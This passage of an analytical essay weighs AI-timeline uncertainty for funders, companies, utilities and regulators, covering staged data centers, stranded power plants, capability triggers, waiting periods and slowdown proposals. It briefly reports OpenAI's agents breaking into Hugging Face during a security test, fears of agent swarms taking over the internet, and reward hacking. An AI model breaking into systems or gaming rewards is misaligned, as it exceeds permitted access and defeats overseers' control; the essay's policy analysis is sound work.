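as much good as an extra dollar for the short one. Even with the second set, where the short timeline has a probability of 60%, it does 2.5 times as much. A funder who becomes more worried about 2027 may therefore still do most good by paying for work aimed at 2035.

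Wiblin reports that Ord draws the same conclusion about careers. Somebody should prepare for each plausible date, but each person can specialize. People who can achieve something now should keep working on it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive sooner.

### Building at once or in stages

Companies face a similar choice when they invest in data centers, but they can often learn about demand before they spend all the money. Suppose a company can build a $10 billion data center at once. There is a 60% chance that demand will be strong, in which case the data center will earn $16 billion over its life. If demand is weak, it will earn $5 billion.

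The company could instead build half the data center for $5 billion and the rest a year later, only if demand proves strong. If demand is weak, half a data center is enough to earn the $5 billion available. If demand is strong, the company loses some income because of the delay.

| Profit in billions | Build at once | Stages, delay costs $1 billion | Stages, delay costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
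| Strong demand (60%) | +6 | +5 | +1 |
| Weak demand (40%) | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.6 |

Staging saves $5 billion if demand is weak, or 0.4 × $5 billion = $2 billion on average. But there is a 60% chance that demand is strong and the delay costs the company money, so staging is worthwhile only if the delay would cost less than about $3.3 billion. If the company were 90% sure of strong demand, staging would save only $0.5 billion on average, and even a $1 billion delay would be too expensive, because its average cost would be $0.9 billion.

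This helps explain why companies with different AI timelines build so differently. It also shows how they can all build too much. A delay may cost one company $5 billion because a competitor takes its customers, but the economy loses much less, since the competitor still serves them.

A company can make staging cheaper by starting the slow, inexpensive steps early. If it spends $0.2 billion on land, permits and places in the queue for turbines, and this cuts the cost of delay from $5 billion to $2 billion, staging earns an average of $2.2 billion, more than building at once. Gas turbines take about five years to arrive, so a place in the queue can be worth far more than its price.

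The same logic applies to renting compute. If chips cost twice as much at short notice as in advance, a company should book each additional block early if the chance of needing it is above one half. If they cost 1.5 times as much, the chance must be above two thirds. Anthropic's expensive short-notice purchases in the third quarter suggest that it had booked too little for that period. Its $895 billion of commitments create the risk that it has booked too much. The company could try to rent out compute it does not need, but if demand fell across the industry, other companies would be trying to rent out theirs too.

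### Power plants that outlast the chips

Chips last about four years, while a power plant or transmission line can last 40. Utilities therefore have to forecast demand much further ahead than their customers do. If a customer leaves early, the plant may become a stranded asset, one that can no longer earn back its cost.

Suppose a utility borrows $500 million at 7% to build a plant for one data center and spreads the cost over 40 years. The payments are about $37.5 million a year. Early payments are mostly interest, so after ten years the utility still owes about $465 million, or 93% of the loan. If the data center then closes and nobody else needs the power, someone must still pay off that debt.

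Who pays depends on who built it:

- **A regulated utility:** usually its other customers, if the regulator approved the plant. With 250,000 customers, each would pay about $150 a year.
- **An independent power company:** its shareholders and lenders.
- **The data center's owner, for a plant on its own site:** the owner, or its lenders if it goes bankrupt.
- **A government that guaranteed the loans:** taxpayers.

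A regulator can protect households by making the data center pay for the plant within its contract. Paying off $500 million in ten years takes about $71 million a year, or $34 million more than before. A $10 billion data center has to earn about $5.8 billion a year, so the extra $34 million would raise the revenue it needs by only 0.6%. A company that refuses such terms may be less sure of its own demand than it claims. The contract also needs a deposit or a guarantee from a financially strong parent company, in case the subsidiary that signed it goes bankrupt.

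If AI falls short of expectations, other customers will probably still use a transmission line into a growing city, so utilities can reasonably build equipment like this ahead of demand. A gas plant beside a remote data center might not have other customers, especially if an investment crash closes many data centers in the region at once. Utilities can reasonably ask AI companies to pay in advance for this kind of plant.

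### Public compute, education and safety research

Governments also buy chips. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, the US Energy Department announced nine supercomputers for three national laboratories, built with technology companies and partly with private money. The largest, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, Solstice would have less than a third of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

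Because chips age quickly, a government can spread its purchases over several years. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, a government that spends a quarter of its budget in each of four years gets about 1.5 times as much computing power as one that spends everything in the first year. But it would have spent only a quarter of its budget in the first year, when university researchers would most need compute if AI is about to accelerate. Renting some compute now and buying the rest in yearly batches prepares a government whether or not AI accelerates soon. A government that keeps some money back could also buy cheaply after a crash.

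Education has the longest delay. A student who begins a four-year degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031. In the calculation above, where the autumn's evidence was three times as likely on an early timeline, the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031 is about 40%. If transformative AI made the degree worthless, the degree would have to be 1.7 times as good as a quick alternative to justify choosing it. Many degrees are, and the actual requirement is lower because an education is useful for more than a job. Training for one AI product or one narrow occupation is much riskier. Schools can limit the risk by teaching general skills first and leaving specialized training for short courses that they can change every year.

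In safety research, slow projects may keep more of their value on short timelines than the 1/(1 − p) rule implies. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI researchers could finish work that people leave incomplete. Without that work to build on, people would have to rely more on AI's own judgment about which directions to pursue. Researchers therefore have good reason to write down their plans, their partial results and why they abandoned ideas. This approach works only if people can trust the AI that continues the research and companies give it time to finish before they build something more powerful.

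### Choices that hold up, and bets

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, and also bad if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. He has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies build it in 2027. If he is right, the most useful work for the shortest timeline is work that delays superintelligence.

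Several choices make sense under all four views of the boom. AI companies can secure permits and grid connections early and buy chips in stages. Utilities can make data centers pay for the plants built for them, which costs a successful AI company little and protects households from paying for the plants if the company fails. Safety researchers can write up their methods so that other people, or AI, can continue their work. Governments can fund some research that will be useful next year and some that will take a decade.

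Other choices are bets on one view:

| Choice | Pays off if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping every project that takes more than two years | AI takes over AI research in 2027 | Progress slows, and nobody has built institutions for the 2030s |
| Leaving safety work until AI is more capable | Computing growth slows before AI can do the research | AI accelerates its own development first |
| Training people only for today's occupations | Organizations take decades to adapt | New companies run mostly by AI replace the old ones |
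| Signing compute contracts that last until 2045 | AI revenue keeps growing quickly | Investors withdraw or customers stop spending more |

A charity with all its savings in AI shares runs a risk whether the timeline is short or long. On a short timeline, the shares would probably be worth most, but the charity would have the least time to spend the money. On a longer one, today's leading companies may lose their lead, or a crash may wipe out much of the shares' value. The charity could sell some of the shares now, spend part of the proceeds on work that can start immediately, and invest the rest outside AI.

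## What different timelines imply for regulation

Legislators face the same uncertainty as utilities and funders, and they usually work more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The Act's longest list of duties concerns high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and companies originally had to comply from August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Companies now have until December 2, 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. If the AI is part of a product that other safety laws already cover, such as a medical device, they have until August 2, 2028.

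If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI may be able to replace the researchers at a leading AI company before the EU's rules on hiring software apply. A new law that started the same process in January 2027 would take effect in August 2033. Toby Ord's broad distribution, adjusted for METR's findings as in the previous section, gives a 40% to 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before then. A law that takes effect in 2033 would be early enough if the economy needs until 2036 or 2066 to adapt.

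The technology also changed while the EU was negotiating. The draft of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators then added such rules, which have applied since August 2025. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to greet another tree. But laws can pass faster than this one did. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to effect, although it is easier to agree on postponing a duty than on creating one.

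### Acting too early or too late

The British researcher David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why regulation is hard to time. While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to reverse.

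The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts under Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may choose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. But because AI can gain a dangerous ability suddenly, governments that wait for strong evidence may have no time left to protect people.

Collingridge worried that late action would fail because of dependence, which builds up over years as hospitals, courts and companies organize themselves around a technology. In the evidence dilemma, late action fails because harm arrives faster than a government can respond. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades should therefore worry more about dependence, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion should worry more about speed.

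### Binding rules now

Binding rules work best if they take effect before models become dangerous, so that careful companies do not lose customers to careless ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law for the United States. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Much of this would apply inside AI companies, where AI research happens, while the EU's high-risk duties apply to particular uses of AI.

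If AI progresses slowly, such a law could spend many years governing a technology its drafters did not foresee. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that strict rules can also drive developers to countries with less oversight. If AI accelerates in 2027, the law would have to pass within months. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in Washington has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could veto a bill.

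Some supporters doubt the rules would be strict enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz backs mandatory risk reports but thinks a company could easily write one that satisfies the law and reveals little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, and kept a separate one as its real policy.

Other critics think the rules would mainly protect the companies that ask for them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say. But sincere people can still propose rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Legislators can reduce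 this problem by exempting small developers.

### Waiting for evidence

Waiting makes most sense if AI's effects arrive gradually. Courts and regulators could then apply existing laws on medicines, discrimination or faulty products, and legislators could fill gaps as they appeared. The small effects on jobs and productivity so far are consistent with gradual change. Companies also want to avoid disasters because these would ruin their reputations. Winter and Bullock accept this but argue that competing companies will spend too little on preventing harm that falls mostly on other people.

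If AI progress accelerates, waiting becomes very risky, because the uncertainty may last until only emergency measures are left, as Ord warned in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Companies also keep much of what is known about AI's role in AI research in private records, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. So a government that waits without requiring companies to disclose anything may still know very little in 2028.

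Waiting to regulate is easier to defend if a government says in advance what evidence would lead it to reconsider. It could, for example, commit to reviewing its policy if AI completes most of the day-long tasks that researchers at an AI company give it. Without such a commitment, officials can keep postponing a decision by asking for more studies.

### Building the power to act later

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose that governments prepare to regulate without yet deciding how. They call this radical optionality, after option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Their list includes:

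- legal authority to collect information from the leading AI companies
- protection for employees who report dangers to the government
- definitions that an agency can update without a new law
- staff and equipment to test models before release
- security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- secure ways to share information with allies

Acting quickly matters most when progress is fast. Suppose that clear evidence of a danger appears while AI time horizons are doubling every four months. A government that needs two years to pass a law acts after six doublings, when horizons are 64 times as long. A government with the staff and authority to act in three months faces horizons only 1.7 times as long. If horizons double every seven months instead, they grow 11 times as long in two years and 1.3 times as long in three months.

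If the danger never appears, taxpayers have paid for an agency that had little to do. Suppose it costs $500 million a year and would prevent $50 billion of damage in a crisis. It is then worth having if the chance of such a crisis is above

0.5 / 50 = 1% a year.

Winter and Bullock go further and argue that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth its cost. That argument is too broad, since it would also justify many of the precautionary rules they reject. They also say their measures would burden companies very little, which is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory testing.

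Their proposal assumes that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, and that there is time to build institutions. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, an agency that starts hiring in January may not be ready. A future government could also misuse powers that legislators meant for emergencies. Narrow definitions, expiry dates and court review would reduce that risk, though each could slow the response.

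### Rules triggered by what models can do

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described another way to avoid choosing a date. A company or government commits in advance that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must either have certain protections in place or hold the model back. In one of his examples, a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get such help from it.

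In the best case, a rule that requires protections only once AI reaches a specified ability suits every timeline. If AI reaches that ability in 2027, the protections are due that year, and if it never does, no one has to put them in place. People who disagree about dates can therefore agree on the rule, provided that someone can measure the ability reliably and early enough.

How early depends on the pace of progress. Suppose that a protection must be ready when models reach a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and that it takes six months to build. If horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in that time. Measured horizons could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler found possible in METR's data. To be safe, work on the protection should start when the measured horizon reaches

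167 / (2.8 × 2.3) ≈ 26 hours.

That is slightly above the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably in May 2026. With a doubling time of seven months, the trigger would be at about 40 hours.

Governments first tried a simpler trigger, training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute is appealing because regulators can track the scarce chips and power that large training runs need, and because a run's size roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, made companies report models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. But developers now get much of their progress from other sources, such as reinforcement learning and training on other models' output, which rules often leave out, as Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* explains. Most of the Claude models that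 Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 calculations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Biden's threshold would have missed these models, which include some of the most capable in the world.

Testing abilities directly avoids this problem but leaves more to judgment. For example, Anthropic's private figure was 1.97 against a threshold of 2. An outside body would have to run the tests, and someone other than the company would have to decide what happens when the result is close.

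### Making society harder to harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Instead of controlling what models can do, governments can make hospitals, banks and power grids harder to attack, or require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

Helen Toner of CSET described the time available for this in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). At first only a few companies can afford to build a model with a new dangerous ability. Better algorithms and cheaper chips then bring the cost down until almost anyone can have it. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. If an ability first costs $1 billion and the cost falls to a third each year, it reaches $10 million after

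log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

If the cost falls to a tenth each year, the buffer is only two years long.

Defenders can have much less time to prepare when a competitor is close behind the leading AI developer. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by withholding Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, from general release and letting selected organizations use it to secure their software.

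Work on resilience is the least likely to be wasted if the timeline is wrong, because better computer security would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Faster progress would not necessarily shorten the buffer before each dangerous ability spreads, but several such abilities could appear within the same few months and overwhelm the people who have to prepare for them. Some threats leave no buffer, because a model that its own developer cannot control can do harm before the technology spreads. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

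### Slowing development

Anyone who thinks regulators, safety researchers and defenders all need more time can also try to slow AI down. Activists and researchers called for a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He attributes the change to the acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

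The AI Futures Project proposed a much longer delay in July 2026, postponing superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland (2026) sets out the steps in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

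Lifland also favors limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could judge whether a model was safe enough. Under the earlier formula, which weights labor and compute equally, halving that compute would slow progress to 0.5^0.5, or about 71%, of its original speed, so a year's progress would take 17 months. If labor cannot replace experiments at all, it would take 24 months.

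### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as people intend). The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period.

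Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models continue to search for better algorithms, and the next model benefits from whatever they find. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Both can be right, since a delay can reduce a company's lead without slowing the industry much.

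Waiting periods do more because they apply to every new model and the delays add up.

| Measure | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. In their simulation, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining the year that Amodei hopes for would take a wait of

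365 / 2.1 ≈ 174 days,

and gaining two years would take almost a year's wait after every new model. The ratio was higher for the 14-day wait, at 2.6, so it may fall further as waits get longer, and the real requirement could be higher still.

Outsiders cannot check a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is finished. Anthropic had already told investors in an October share-sale document that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. That makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk, but it also means the November announcement was only partly new.

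Some critics want much more than a slight slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 to 85 km/h doesn't help and the driver has to stop. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

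### A limit on how capable models may be

*People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, instead calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the test to be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The company says it paused training and evaluation of its best models in September to work on safety, without knowing whether its competitors would do the same.

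As a yardstick, OpenAI proposes perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. One first calculates the loss, the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Unlike a benchmark that models can solve completely, perplexity has no ceiling. It also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss, as a METR researcher noted in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

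Four days later, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but he thinks it would make a poor limit because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家 lists the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

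| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once their plans depend on it. They could put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time at the limit to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside companies, and waiting periods.

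Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 support him. They are strong evidence against using perplexity alone, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's proposal, which adds other evaluations. However, OpenAI has not said which of those evaluations would count when they disagree with perplexity.

### The case against slowing down

People who oppose a slowdown often start by arguing that if AI speeds up medicine, every year of delay means some patients die of diseases that doctors could have cured. Amodei takes this argument seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

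Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects to the regulator. In his view, Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Elections, courts and published criteria can restrain officials, but a regulator that depends on the companies' expertise could easily come to share their interests.

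A pause in large training runs might also lead to a more sudden jump in ability than steady progress would. If total AI compute keeps tripling each year, the first run after a one-year pause could be about three times as large as the last one before it. A pause that also limited chip purchases or research would reduce this risk, but it would cost more and need much closer inspection.

The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk argues that this is less likely than many people think, because Chinese companies depend heavily on American work. They train on the output of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. With about a sixteenth of the compute, they trail by 6 to 7 months, but without American work to draw on they would trail by 13 to 14. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies will have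 less to copy.

This supports a slower pace more than a full stop. During a stop, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models and might catch up within about seven months, after which they would have to advance on their own. Amodei estimates the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most, but hopes to gain a year or two. Without an agreement with China, American companies could gain that much time only if Chinese progress slowed too.

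ChinaTalk expects that delaying releases for longer safety testing would preserve or even widen the American lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from new models. But the delay would do little to slow AI research inside American companies, which could use the unreleased models.

### Fast action by the US government

In 2026 the US government acted on AI much faster than the EU had. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's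 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

An intelligence explosion would require roughly this speed. But Congress wrote export controls to govern what leaves the country, and it is unclear how far officials may use them to decide which models Americans can buy. A company may call the framework voluntary, but it has to consider what happened to Anthropic. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about how the framework works, so outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass.

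A new president could also end the framework as quickly as Trump ended Biden's reporting rule. And because the framework covers models before release, it may miss those that companies use for their own research, which matter most for an intelligence explosion. Amodei's proposal addresses both problems, at least in principle. It would also give the government power over internal use, under a defined procedure that makes secret or arbitrary decisions harder. Congress could write that procedure into law without losing the framework's speed.

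### The approaches under each view of the boom

Measures that build resilience or provide the power to act later are the best choices when the timeline is unknown, because they have few downsides if AI progresses slowly and save time if it progresses quickly. They are not enough if AI takes over AI research in 2027. In that case, most of the useful measures are ones that companies or governments can put in place within months, such as waiting periods, limits on research compute and access for outside evaluators.

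| Approach | AI speeds up its own development | Progress slows as compute grows more slowly | Society adapts over decades | Investors withdraw first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules now | Useful if they apply within months and cover internal use | Could be ready before the most capable models | Likely to age badly unless easy to amend | Add costs when companies are short of money |
| Waiting for evidence | Probably too late | Reasonable if companies must disclose more | Works best here, though dependence can build up | Cheap, but a quiet market may hide continuing progress |
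| Building the power to act later | Valuable, but may not be ready by 2027 | Enough time to hire and train staff | Modest cost for little early use | Agencies could hire experts whom companies lay off |
| Rules triggered by capability | Need early triggers and outside measurement | Enough time to improve the tests | Rarely triggered, so cheap | Stay in reserve until progress resumes |
| Stronger defenses | Help against misuse, less against loss of control | Defenders have longer buffers | Useful in any case | Useful, but public money may be scarce |
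| Slowing development | Most valuable here, and hardest to agree on | Adds a little to a slowdown that comes anyway | Delays benefits for little gain in safety | Mostly unnecessary while spending falls |
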